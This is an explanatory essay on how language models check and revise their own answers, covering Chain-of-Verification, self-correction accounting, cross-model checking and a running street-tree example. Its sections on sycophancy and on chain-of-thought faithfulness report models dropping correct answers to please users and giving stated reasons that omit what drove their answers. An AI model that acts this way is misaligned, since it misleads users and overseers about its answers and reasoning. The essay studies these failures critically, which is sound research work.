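In the self-applied version, the model runs the test on its own statements without a person guiding it. Vidotto demonstrated this in a single session and did not measure accuracy. In the published extract, the model assigned the label UNK, with 20% confidence, to the statement that researchers have already validated the test on people, although the preprint makes clear that they haven't. "False" would have been more accurate, but the scheme has no such label. For another statement, that self-application makes a model more transparent, the model gave as evidence the same chat in which it was making the claim.

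Vidotto recommends that a person guide the test when accuracy matters. The suggested outside check is probably the most useful line of the output, because it still helps when the label is wrong. For the street-tree answer, a good check would be to open the 2021 study.

### Whether the checker sees the draft

These procedures differ in how much of the original answer the model can see while it checks.

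| Procedure | What the model sees while checking |
|---|---|
| CRIT | The whole document, including its claim |
| Socratic Questioning | Its own answer when it states its confidence, but only the hints on the next attempt |
| Maieutic prompting | One explanation at a time, without the original statement |
| Chain-of-Verification, joint | The draft |
| Chain-of-Verification, factored | One question, without the draft or the other answers |
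| SelfCheck | The goal of a step and the lines it depends on, but not the step |
| Socratic Stress Test | Its whole answer, in the same conversation |

When a model checks its draft with the draft still in the prompt, it is more likely to repeat what the draft says. Hiding the draft prevents this copying, but a mistake the model makes every time will still appear in the check.

The best evidence for hiding the draft comes from the joint and two-step versions of CoVe, which differ mainly in whether the model can see the draft when it answers the questions. Hiding it raised the share of correct items from 29% to 36% on the easier lists and from 15% to 21% on the harder ones. Each kind had fewer than 60 questions, but the factored version also beat the joint one on all four tasks that Dhuliawala and colleagues tried. In SelfCheck, GPT-3.5 judged solutions to 100 MathQA questions with 66.7% accuracy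 when it redid each step, and with 63.1% when it had the same background information but looked at the step and searched it for errors. This result also favors hiding the draft, but the gap is small enough to be chance.

A question can reveal a claim from the draft even when the prompt doesn't include the draft. For example, "What did the 2021 study of street trees find?" assumes that the study exists, and a model that has never seen the draft may invent findings for it. The question "What research compares tree planting with heat deaths?" assumes much less.

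SelfCheck can similarly carry an error into the check, because the model infers the goal of a step from the step itself. Suppose a solution compares total heat deaths in two cities when it should compare deaths per resident. The model will probably state the goal as comparing the totals, so it will compare them again, get the same result and report agreement.

Some checks require the model to see the draft. It can't notice that an answer contradicts the draft without seeing both, so "factor and revise" brings the draft back for a final comparison. To judge whether a conclusion follows from its reasons, as CRIT tries to do, the model has to see the conclusion. It makes sense to hide the draft while the model recalls facts or calculates, and to show it when the model has to compare answers or judge an argument.

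### What current models do without these prompts

Reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, now do much of what these procedures had to prompt for. They often break a hard problem into parts, check intermediate results and start again if something looks wrong. This has probably made templates such as Socratic Questioning unnecessary for mathematics and physics problems. In 2023, the best score from such templates on competition mathematics was under 12%. By October 2026, OpenAI was posting hundreds of a model's research manuscripts.

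Reasoning models, however, don't separate the check from the draft. A chain of thought is one continuous text, so the model checks a result with that result already in its context, as in the joint version of CoVe. Current models may be less inclined to copy from their own drafts than Llama 65B was, but checking a result without the draft still requires a new conversation, opened by either the user or a program.

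*Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* (2025) describes CoVe as one of the methods for reducing hallucination, though its summary of the four steps doesn't mention hiding the draft. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) combines self-verification with retrieval, in which a program fetches documents for the model to read. It warns that without external data CoVe may confirm wrong answers, especially in fields such as engineering, where the details are specialised and often change. In 2023, Dhuliawala and colleagues had already suggested adding retrieval to CoVe.

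### Eight questions about street trees

A reader can try the factored version of CoVe by hand on the model's answer to the city council: "Street trees help cities cope with heat. A 2021 study found fewer heat deaths in cities that planted more of them, so planting is the best use of the heat budget." Each question below goes into a new conversation that doesn't contain this answer.

| Question | Can the model answer from memory? | What needs a look at the world |
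|---|---|---|
| 1. How do street trees affect the temperature of a street? | Yes, in general terms | The size of the effect in this city |
| 2. Which deaths do this country's statistics count as heat deaths? | Not reliably | The statistics office's current definition |
| 3. What research from 2021 compares tree planting with heat deaths across cities? | No, because it may invent a study | A search, and then the papers themselves |
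| 4. How many street trees did each large city plant, and what was its heat-death rate? | No | Planting records and death records |
| 5. How might cities that plant many trees differ from cities that plant few? | Yes, it can list wealth, climate and air conditioning | Whether these cities do differ in those ways |
| 6. How long does a newly planted tree take to give useful shade? | Roughly | The species and the growing conditions here |
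| 7. What else can a city do to prevent heat deaths? | Yes, it can list warnings, cooled public rooms and visits to elderly people | What this city already does |
| 8. What would each measure cost here, and how many deaths would it prevent? | No | Local prices and evidence on each measure |

The model will probably answer all eight questions, and its answers to questions 3, 4 and 8 may look as precise as the rest. The middle column therefore has to come from the user or from a program that sends certain kinds of question to a search tool.

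Next, the model compares the answers with the draft. If the answer to question 3 cites a different study, or none, the council should suspect the one in the draft. If it cites the same study, the council still has to open it, because a model can invent the same reference twice.

The answers to questions 5 and 7 weaken the draft more, although neither contradicts it. Wealth might explain the lower death rate, and the draft calls planting "the best use" of the money without comparing it with anything else. A comparison step that checks only for contradictions would miss both problems. The prompt must also instruct the model to check whether the conclusion still follows given these answers.

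After this questioning, and before anyone checks a source, the model could reasonably defend only a much shorter answer: "Street trees cool the streets they shade. I haven't seen the records needed to tell whether planting more of them would prevent deaths here, or whether it would do so more cheaply than other measures."

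## Whether models improve their answers by questioning themselves

Most people will type "Are you sure?" or "Check your answer" and accept the reply, rather than put eight questions to a model in eight new conversations. Researchers call it intrinsic self-correction when a model revises its own answer without an external check. The model may fix a mistake this way, but it may also replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

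### Errors repaired and correct answers spoiled

Whether revision helps is a matter of simple accounting:

new accuracy = old accuracy + errors repaired − correct answers spoiled.

All four are shares of the total number of questions. If a is the old accuracy, c is the share of wrong answers that the model repairs and k is the share of correct answers that it spoils, then

new accuracy = a + (1 − a)c − ak.

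Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, then questions itself and fixes 20% of its errors. That adds 4 correct answers, so its score falls if it also changes more than 4 of the original 80 (5%) to wrong answers. A model that starts with 50 correct answers and fixes 20% of its errors gains 10, so its score falls only if it changes more than 10 of the original 50 (20%) to wrong answers.

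| Correct at first, out of 100 | Errors repaired, at 20% | Correct answers it can spoil without a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| 80 | 4 | 4 of 80 (5%) |
| 90 | 2 | 2 of 90 (2.2%) |
| 95 | 1 | 1 of 95 (1.1%) |

The more accurate a model already is, the better it must be at telling its right answers from its wrong ones to improve by questioning itself. At 80% accuracy, the share of wrong answers it corrects must be more than four times the share of right answers it changes to wrong ones. At 95%, it must be more than nineteen times as high. A model that can't tell them apart, and so has the same rate for both, improves only if it starts below 50%.

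Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, reports two cases in which models repaired the same share of their errors but only one became more accurate. Llama-3.1-8B repaired 35% of its errors on GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems, and spoiled 19.1% of its correct answers. Its accuracy rose by 25.5 percentage points. Llama-3.1-70B repaired 35% of its errors on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, and spoiled only 5.4% of its correct answers, but its accuracy fell by 1.1 points. The 8B model started with only 230 correct answers out of 1,319, so its 381 repairs would have outweighed the damage even if it had spoiled all 230. The 70B model started at 89% accuracy, so it had few errors to repair, and spoiling more than 4.2% of its correct answers was enough to make it less accurate overall.

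### Where the early gains came from

In 2023 several papers reported that models greatly improved their answers by criticising them. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that some of these experiments had used the answer key. The program compared each answer with the key and asked for a revision only if the answer was wrong, so the model could never change a correct answer to a wrong one. Huang and colleagues ran the procedure with and without the key, for up to two rounds of revision.

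| Model and questions | First answer | Revised, with the key | Revised, without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |

The 89.7% is only 1.8 points higher than the score from replacing wrong answers with guesses. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so a program that replaced each wrong answer with a random pick from the remaining four, and had two tries, would fix half of the errors and score 87.9%.

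Without the answer key, every score fell, and the wording of the review prompt made little difference. Huang, Chen and colleagues tested three review prompts on GPT-4-Turbo, including one in which they told it the answer might be either correct or incorrect. After one round of review, its score on GSM8K fell from 91.5% to between 88% and 91%.

Other gains came from a weak first prompt. On a task that required writing a sentence containing given words, published self-correction prompts had raised the score from 44% to 67%. But the feedback prompt described the task more fully than the first prompt did. When Huang, Chen and colleagues put the fuller instructions into the first prompt, the first answers scored 81.8%, and self-correction then lowered the score to 75.1%.

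In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed research up to May 2024 and found the same two problems elsewhere. In Self-Refine, a well-known method, some of the examples for the model's first answer had wrong labels, while the examples for the revision were sound. In experiments on removing harmful content, researchers often hadn't asked the model to avoid such content in its first answer. Kamoi and colleagues concluded that no major study had shown models correcting themselves through prompting alone on general tasks under fair conditions. They thought the difficulty was finding the error, since models could usually revise an answer given reliable feedback.

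Small models seem to struggle to correct their mistakes even when they are given the right answers. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) gave each of eight models, ranging from 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, the correct answers to the questions it had got wrong, and asked it to write itself hints that didn't reveal them. The models then tried again with the hints. Accuracy rose by an average of only 4.4 points, even though it couldn't fall, since the models retried only their wrong answers. Longer hints tended to go with smaller gains. They argue that a model that can't identify its mistake when it has the answer is unlikely to do so without it. That is plausible, but the test also required the models to write useful hints without giving the answers away, which is a separate skill.

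### Tasks that supply their own check

Kamoi and colleagues made an exception for tasks in which checking an answer is much easier than finding one. Chain-of-Verification, for example, could check the names on a list one at a time. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues tested this idea on newer models in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) and found the largest gains on SAT, a logic problem.

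A SAT problem is a list of conditions on variables that can each be true or false. For example:

(x₁ or not x₂) and (x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or not x₃).

The task is to choose values that make every bracket true. If a model sets all three variables to true, the first two brackets are true but the third is false. Checking each bracket therefore reveals the error and its location. Changing x₃ to false fixes it. With 20 variables there are over a million combinations, but checking one only requires going through the list of brackets. A combination that passes is certain to be correct, because the question sets no other conditions.

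Stav and colleagues gave five models 234 such problems, then asked each model to check its answer bracket by bracket and correct it if necessary. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

| Model | Correct at first | Repaired | Spoiled | Correct after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 81 | 76 | 5 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 142 | 53 | 1 | 194 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 177 | 42 | 0 | 219 |
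| DeepSeek V3.1 | 184 | 34 | 1 | 217 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 227 | 7 | 0 | 234 |

The models also appeared to improve on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, but the balance of corrected and spoiled answers was quite different. DeepSeek V3.1 went from 27 correct answers out of 200 to 40. It corrected 30 errors but spoiled 17 of its 27 correct answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept only 5 of its 22 correct answers and still finished with 27, a gain small enough to be chance. Both models' scores rose because they started with so few correct answers to spoil. If DeepSeek had started at 50% and corrected and spoiled answers at the same rates, its score would have fallen to about 27%.

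A third benchmark, BIG-Bench Extra Hard, contains 23 kinds of task. Stav and colleagues had two other models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, rate how easy each kind is to verify. The ratings correlated with the average gain from revision (0.65). Scores rose by 12.7 points on arithmetic with times and dates and by 7.9 on sorting words, but fell by 4.3 on recommending films and by 3.4 on spotting sarcasm. But zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from clues who owns what, gained the most (16.2 points) despite a below-average rating, and the task with the highest rating gained only 3.1.

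The first prompts may still have been weak. The first SAT prompt asks for values that satisfy every condition, but only the second explains how to check the conditions one by one. For many of the BIG-Bench questions, the first prompt requires a short answer, while the later ones ask for a critique and reasoning. Stav and colleagues made sure that the later prompts added no facts about the task, but a method for checking can help as much as a fact, and they could have included it in the first prompt. They also didn't compare revision with a majority vote that used the same amount of computation. Their results are good evidence that a second pass can help on checkable tasks, but not that it is the best use of the extra computation.

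For the city council, self-checking should therefore work better on some parts of an answer than on others. If the council asks for a planting plan that costs no more than £2 million, covers all nine districts and puts no tall species under power lines, the model can check its plan against each condition. But rereading the plan can't show whether it will prevent heat deaths, because the question doesn't contain that information.

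### One more pass by 29 open models

Zhang ran a wider test on 29 models with public weights, using BoolQ, GSM8K and Corr2Cause, which asks whether a causal claim follows from a set of correlations. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, almost half of the total. The poor results on BoolQ are consistent with the models' high initial accuracy there, between 78% and 91%, which left more correct answers to spoil than wrong ones to fix.

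On BoolQ, Zhang also gave 11 models five instructions for revising the same first answers. Some encouraged the model to keep its answer and some to change it. All five lowered average accuracy. A neutral request to double-check lowered it the least, and pressing the model to switch introduced more errors than it corrected.

Some of the figures probably reflect formatting more than judgement. Devstral 2 fell from 91.4% to 30.5% on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions on which random guessing would score about 50%. The program marks answers it can't read as wrong, so many of the revised answers may have been unreadable. Llama-3.1-8B's first score on GSM8K, 17.4%, is also suspiciously low, given that GPT-3.5 scored 75.9% in 2023. If the prompt or a length limit lowered that first score, then the model's gain of 25.5 points is partly another effect of a weak first prompt. Zhang could check the original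 records for only two of the 82 cases, and the study included no commercial frontier models.

One way to reduce the damage is to revise only the answers that seem likely to benefit. Zhang trained small classifiers to select these using features of the first answer, such as the probability the model had assigned to its own words. On BoolQ, revising every answer lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score from 80.8% to 72.3%, but revising only the selected answers raised it to 86.0%. On Corr2Cause, revising every answer raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, while using the classifier left it at 56.1%. Zhang describes these comparisons as exploratory. The classifiers also needed training questions with known answers, so the selection was not a purely internal check.

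### When the doubt itself changes the answer

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along with the user at the expense of accuracy. "Are you sure?" contains no information about the topic, but a model can still respond as if the user wants a different answer. According to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), a 2023 experiment by Philippe Laban and colleagues found that this question alone changed 46% of answers, averaged across ten models and seven tasks.

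It is sometimes reasonable for a model to reconsider an answer when challenged. People who know a subject probably challenge wrong answers more often than right ones, so a challenge from such a person is some evidence of a mistake. But a challenge isn't evidence if a program sends it after every answer. A model that can't distinguish these two situations may give up correct answers for no reason.

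*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) measured how one line from the user affects a model's answer. It tested eleven commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, with about 760,000 short exchanges. Each contained a question, the model's answer, the user's line and a request to answer again. Huang and Zhang repeated every exchange without the user's line, since models sometimes change their answers merely because someone asks twice. The difference between the two results is the effect of the line itself.

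For most of the questions, the model had to judge whether someone's action in one of 240 short moral stories was wrong or acceptable. The table shows the percentage-point increase in changed answers when the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently and when the user expressed only mild doubt.

| Model | Opposite opinion | Mild doubt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
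| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

How readily a model gave way to opinions was generally unrelated to how readily it gave way to doubt. Across ten models, the two rankings had an average correlation of almost exactly zero. A developer who tests a model only with "I think you're wrong, it's acceptable" therefore learns very little about how it will respond to "Are you sure?", which is closer to what a Socratic questioner would ask.

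Huang and Zhang had also collected 21 answers to each moral question beforehand. A stated opinion had an effect about 40 points larger where those answers were split than where all 21 agreed. Even where all 21 agreed, the opinion changed an extra 17.5% of Claude Sonnet 5's answers. A model can therefore give the same answer every time someone asks a question and still change it after one sentence of disagreement.

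The moral stories have no agreed correct answers, so a change of verdict isn't necessarily a mistake. Huang and Zhang therefore also used arithmetic problems. Under pressure, one model reworked the problem and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any working. Counting only changed answers would not distinguish these two models.

The amount of pressure a user applies also matters, though the findings differ on some points. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that more aggressive challenges, such as an order to correct the answer immediately, produced more agreement. Huang and Zhang found that insults had less effect than polite disagreement, perhaps because insults contain no instruction. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), all three models yielded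 to a wrong opinion more often after several rounds than after one. A long Socratic conversation could have a similar effect if its questions keep hinting at the same conclusion.

A challenge can also lead to a better answer if the model has room to think. In *Room to Reconsider*, Ook Lee (2026) gave four small open models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, and ARC, a set of school science questions. Lee then told the models, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and let them reply freely up to a limit before giving a final answer.

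| Model and questions | Limit in tokens | Correct at first | Errors repaired | Correct answers spoiled | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 65.8% | 12.3% | 8.4% | −1.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 66.0% | 43.2% | 13.6% | +5.7 points |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 70.2% | 21.8% | 13.0% | −2.6 points |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 70.5% | 43.1% | 12.6% | +3.8 points |
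| OLMo-2-7B, ARC | 1,024 | 76.6% | 36.8% | 12.8% | −1.2 points |

With longer replies, the Qwen models corrected far more errors, while the number of correct answers they changed to wrong ones stayed about the same or rose slightly. At the rates in the last row, OLMo's accuracy would have stayed the same if it had started at 74.2%. It started just above that, and its loss in accuracy is small enough to be due to chance.

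Ook Lee suggests that the challenge works as feedback when a model has room to reason. But the program made the models give their first answer as a single letter, with no reasoning. Much of the improvement may come from letting them work the problem out, which they could have done before answering, rather than from the challenge itself. Separating the two effects would require comparing the challenge with a neutral invitation to think the question through.

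Making a model more stubborn is a poor solution because it can also stop the model from correcting its mistakes. When Ook Lee altered the internal activity of Qwen3-4B, the rate at which it gave up correct answers fell from 6.1% to zero, but the rate at which it repaired wrong ones also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%. The model had no room to reason in this experiment, and the result might differ if it did. An instruction not to change an answer without a reason had no measurable effect. Users also can't rely on the tone of a reply to tell whether a model has changed its answer. OLMo began about 80% of its long replies on MMLU by conceding to the user, yet it kept about 80% of its correct answers.

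### Whether the stated reasons produced the answer

A Socratic questioner asks for the reasons behind an answer and then challenges them. This assumes that the answer depends on those reasons, which may not be true of a language model.

Researchers test whether a model's stated reasons led to its answer by changing the question or the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. For example, they might add to a multiple-choice question that a colleague who knows the subject favours option C. If the model then switches from B to C but its stated reasons don't mention the colleague, they omit what changed its answer. Researchers can also insert a mistake into the model's written reasoning. If the final answer stays the same, it probably didn't depend on that step.

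*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) summarises the main results. In 2023, experiments by the Turpin and Lanham groups showed that a chain of thought often justifies an answer after the fact rather than recording how the model reached it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints into questions and found that reasoning models rarely mentioned the hints that had influenced them. A longer chain of thought can evidently still omit the important reason.

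Newer experiments by Huang and Zhang tested whether written reasons help a model keep its answer when a user disagrees. They replaced the model's first answer to a moral question with a prepared one, either a bare verdict or a verdict with reasons that the same model had written. Then the user disagreed. Across nine models, including the reasons reduced the effect of the disagreement by only 3.1 points, or by 6.3 points in the five models that changed their answers most readily. Filler of the same length, which claimed careful thought but contained no argument, provided much of the same protection. For most models, then, the appearance of deliberation seems to have mattered more than the argument. In the arithmetic problems, a planted derivation could protect a wrong answer as well as a right one.

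This complicates the advice to ask a model for its reasons. A model that has written a long defence of its answer may keep that answer partly because the defence is long, which is another reason to check an answer in a new conversation.

### Models explaining their own errors

People often ask a model why it made a mistake, and it usually gives an explanation. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Brianne Lee (2026) compared the quality of such explanations with the quality of the models' judgement. Three college students had written by hand about whether they were happy. A 17-year-old boy gave the most formal and hesitant answer, a 45-year-old man wrote about wanting season tickets for ice hockey, and the third writer was a 28-year-old woman. Six models had to match each text to an age and gender and state their confidence. In 603 sessions, they then learned who had written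 each text and had to explain their choices.

The first two columns of figures come from sessions in which the models saw only the texts and the possible ages. The last column shows how many explanations contained "stereotype" or a related word, and it also includes two other versions of the task.

| Model | Correct matches | Average confidence | Explanations mentioning stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|
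| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 18 of 96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 10 of 52 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 16 of 114 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 5 of 113 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 2 of 114 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 68 of 114 |

Random matching would be right 33% of the time. Brianne Lee points out that DeepSeek V4 criticised itself most and judged least accurately. This is partly to be expected, because a model that makes more mistakes has more to criticise. But GPT-4o was about as inaccurate and mentioned stereotypes in only 2 of 114 explanations, so how much a model criticises itself seems to be largely a matter of style. DeepSeek also opened 108 of its 114 explanations by thanking the user.

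DeepSeek's diagnosis may well have been correct, but anyone who saw the texts and the true ages could have made it without knowing what had happened inside the model. In another version of the task, Brianne Lee tested whether the insight helped when models were given it beforehand. She added a sentence reminding them that writers adapt to their readers, as a student does when writing for a teacher. GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 63% to 84%. DeepSeek went from 23% to 18%, a difference that could be chance, so there was no sign that the reminder helped it.

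Stated confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o stated higher confidence, on average, when they were wrong than when they were right. A procedure that questions an answer only when the model's stated confidence is low would have missed many of their mistakes.

This small study used three texts whose obvious clues were misleading, so its accuracy figures are weak evidence of how well models judge writers in general. Counting one word is also a rough way to measure self-criticism. Each session ended with the explanation, so the study could not test whether explaining a mistake would have improved the model's next answer in the same conversation.

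### Judging an argument on its merits

A defender of self-questioning can reply that none of this matters, because an argument's quality depends only on its premises and logic. Popper similarly thought that how someone arrives at a scientific theory is a matter for psychology and has no bearing on whether the theory survives testing. Readers can check every line of a proof even if the model guessed the theorem before writing the proof. They can also check a solution to a SAT problem, however the model found it.

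The reply is convincing when readers can check the whole argument, but with most advice they can't. Suppose the council mentions that the mayor is keen on street trees, and the model recommends planting them because they give shade, clean the air and need little upkeep. All three reasons may be true, and the council can judge them on their merits, but it can't judge the reasons the model left out. If the mayor had been keen on cooled public rooms, the model might have given three good reasons for those instead. If the model can write a persuasive case for whatever the user seems to want, it will produce one for planting whether or not planting is the best choice. By the arithmetic used earlier for tests, a case that is equally likely to appear either way shouldn't change anyone's confidence.

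What led to the recommendation also matters to anyone who will use the model again. If it was shade, the model should advise against planting in a district whose streets already have plenty, but if it was the mayor's enthusiasm, the model may recommend trees there too. The council could correct a stated reason by showing the model that upkeep is expensive, but if upkeep never influenced the recommendation, the model may give a different reason and recommend planting again.

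The council can test this without access to the model's internals. It can ask the same question in two new conversations, leaving out the mayor's opinion in one and reversing it in the other, and repeat each version several times because answers vary by chance. If the recommendation changes to match the mayor's stated opinion, the council shouldn't treat the model's argument as independent advice, even if every reason in it is true. If the recommendation stays the same, the council can largely rule out the mayor's opinion as the cause. It would have to test other possible influences separately, and it can only test the ones it thinks of.

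## Checks that draw on other models, tools and new observations

Asking the question again without mentioning the mayor removes the mayor's influence, but it doesn't correct anything the model learned wrongly, because both conversations run on the same weights. To catch that kind of mistake, the council needs another model, a tool or new observations. The table lists seven options, starting with the one most closely tied to the model that made the claim. A "family" is a set of models that one developer builds in several sizes, with much the same training.

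| What does the checking | A mistake it can catch | A mistake it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The same model, after training as a checker | A slip it used to approve, such as a wrong step in a sum | Something it has learned wrongly |
| A model of the same family | A slip that a larger relative doesn't make | Whatever both learned from the same text |
| A model of another family | A quirk of one developer's training | A mistake that most websites repeat |
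| A document that a search finds | An invented study | An error in the document, or a misreading of it |
| A program that somebody runs | Bad arithmetic | The wrong data, or the wrong calculation |
| A proof checker | A gap in a proof | A theorem that isn't the one people meant |
| A new measurement | A false belief that every model and document shares | Anything the instrument or the comparison can't tell apart |

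A more independent check isn't always more useful. A proof checker is far better than any measurement for checking a theorem, but it can't check a claim about heat deaths.

### Training a model to judge its own answers

In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of each of three small Qwen models on maths problems from the same collection. The first copy earned a reward for each correct answer, and the second for correctly judging whether its own answers were right. In both cases, a program compared the answers with a key. The second copy judged equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so it couldn't do well by approving everything.

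The researchers then asked all the copies to judge solutions written by a different model. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Model size | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve problems doesn't teach a model to judge solutions. That looks right for the two smaller models, but for the largest, training on solving improved judging almost as much as training on judging did. Copies trained only to judge were also about as good at solving problems as copies trained to solve them. The largest model's judge-trained copy scored 38.4% on solving, against 38.9% for its solve-trained copy, and used about a quarter as many tokens.

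A graph in the paper shows that the smallest model clearly improved at judging its own answers during training. A second experiment gives some idea of how much this helps. The model answered each problem many times, and a program combined the majority vote with the model's verdicts on its own answers. Before the model was trained as a judge, adding the verdicts changed the scores on four sets of problems by between −3.6 and +0.2 points. After training, the changes ranged from zero to +3.4 points. The largest gain was on AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems, so it amounts to one more correct answer.

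The training also left out the mistakes that are hardest to catch. Chen and colleagues discarded every problem that the model got wrong on all its attempts, because such problems are usually too hard for it to learn from. But when a model gets a problem wrong in the same way every time, asking it again doesn't reveal the mistake. The method also needs an answer key, which exists for maths exercises but not for questions about the effect of street trees.

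### A second model's opinion

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared models that checked their own solutions, those of relatives and those of unrelated models. They used 37 open models and nine sets of problems, ranging from Sudoku to general knowledge. For each pair they calculated what they call verifier gain:

gain = share of approved answers that are right − share of all answers that are right.

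Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 problems right, and a checker approves 95% of the right answers and half of the wrong ones. The checker approves 57 right answers and 20 wrong ones, so 74% of the approved answers are right, a gain of 14 points over the model alone. If it approves 90% of the wrong answers instead, the gain is about one point. A checker can also be accurate without improving the results. If a model is right 95% of the time, a checker that approves all its answers judges 95% of them correctly, but the approved answers are still only 95% right.

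Models gained least from checking their own answers, slightly more from checking answers by other models in the same family, and most from checking answers by models in a different family. Models that were better at solving problems approved more of the wrong answers from themselves or their own family, and slightly fewer of the wrong answers from other families. Lu and colleagues also measured how similar two models' written solutions were, in 24 pairings within families and 108 pairings across families. Checkers approved more wrong solutions when the two models' solutions were more similar.

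They also suggest that the strongest models gained so little from rereading their own work because these models had already checked it while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" or "wait" appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 models' solutions and 73% of the DeepSeek models', compared with 1–2% for two older families. But these phrases don't prove that a model checked its work, and Chen and colleagues cite analyses in which most such passages had little effect on the final answer. If that is true here, those passages can't explain why rereading helped so little, and it seems more likely that whatever caused a model's mistake also caused it to approve the mistake on rereading.

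Unrelated checkers may have an advantage partly because some are stronger than the models they check. The averages include such pairings, and a strong checker should help a weak model whatever family it comes from. A council that already uses the best model it can get would have to check it with a weaker one, so the averages may not apply. The gain also depends on letting the first model keep trying until the checker approves an answer, which doesn't help if the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

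### Different models, same mistake

The earlier calculation about witnesses showed that a second opinion adds much less if both sources tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong had picked the same wrong option. They agreed more often if they came from the same developer or used the same basic architecture, and also if both were accurate overall. The link with accuracy may be because accurate models get only the hard questions wrong, and a hard question often has one especially tempting wrong answer. Whatever the reason, a council that replaces two mediocre models with two excellent ones will see fewer mistakes, but the models will share a larger proportion of those that remain.

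*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a benchmark from October 2026, reports that when several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Shared mistakes explain some of this gap, but weaker models can also outvote a stronger one even when their mistakes are unrelated.

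The paper adds that at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, and presents this as a sign that the group "knows" the answer. This is weak evidence, because if 15 people guessed at random on questions with four options, at least one of them would be right 98.7% of the time.

Agreement on a wrong answer can also mean that the answer key is wrong, so the key should be checked when unrelated models all disagree with it. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that all 37 models tested missed 160 of more than 12,000 questions. Each of the 160 had nine wrong options, so if the models had picked among them at random, the most popular would have attracted about 23% of the models. All 37 chose the same wrong option on one question, and 36 did so on six others. The paper attributes this kind of agreement to flaws in the test.

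### Documents and programs

A web search can expose a mistake that every model shares, provided it finds a source written by someone who checked the facts. It can also find changes made after the model's training ended, such as a new way for the statistics office to count heat deaths.

But much of what a search finds is the same kind of text that the models learned from. Ten websites that repeat a figure from one old press release count as one source. Once a fake study has appeared in the reference lists of a few published papers, a search for its title will find those papers. A hurried reader may take that as proof that the study exists, so the council needs to find the study itself.

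Running a program is the obvious way to check a calculation. If the model miscalculates a heat-death rate in its chain of thought, a few lines of Python will give a different number. But the program will not detect that the data came from the wrong column, and a model that chose the wrong column will probably choose it again when it writes the program. Software tests have a similar weakness. They cover only the inputs that somebody thought of, and a model that has misunderstood the task can write both a faulty program and tests that the program passes. The tests are a better check if the user writes them before the model writes the program.

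### When checking is easier than producing

Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes a few seconds and doesn't require knowing how someone found the two numbers.

Lu and colleagues found larger gains on problems of this sort, such as Sudoku and logic puzzles, which can take a very long time to solve but are quick to check. Gains were also larger on school and competition maths. They were smaller on general knowledge and specialised science, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it. For example, a model without information about when a treaty was signed can't produce the right year or recognise it.

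The shortcut often works for a claim but not for its opposite. A model that claims a logic puzzle has a solution can show the solution, but if it claims that there isn't one, it has to rule out every possible combination.

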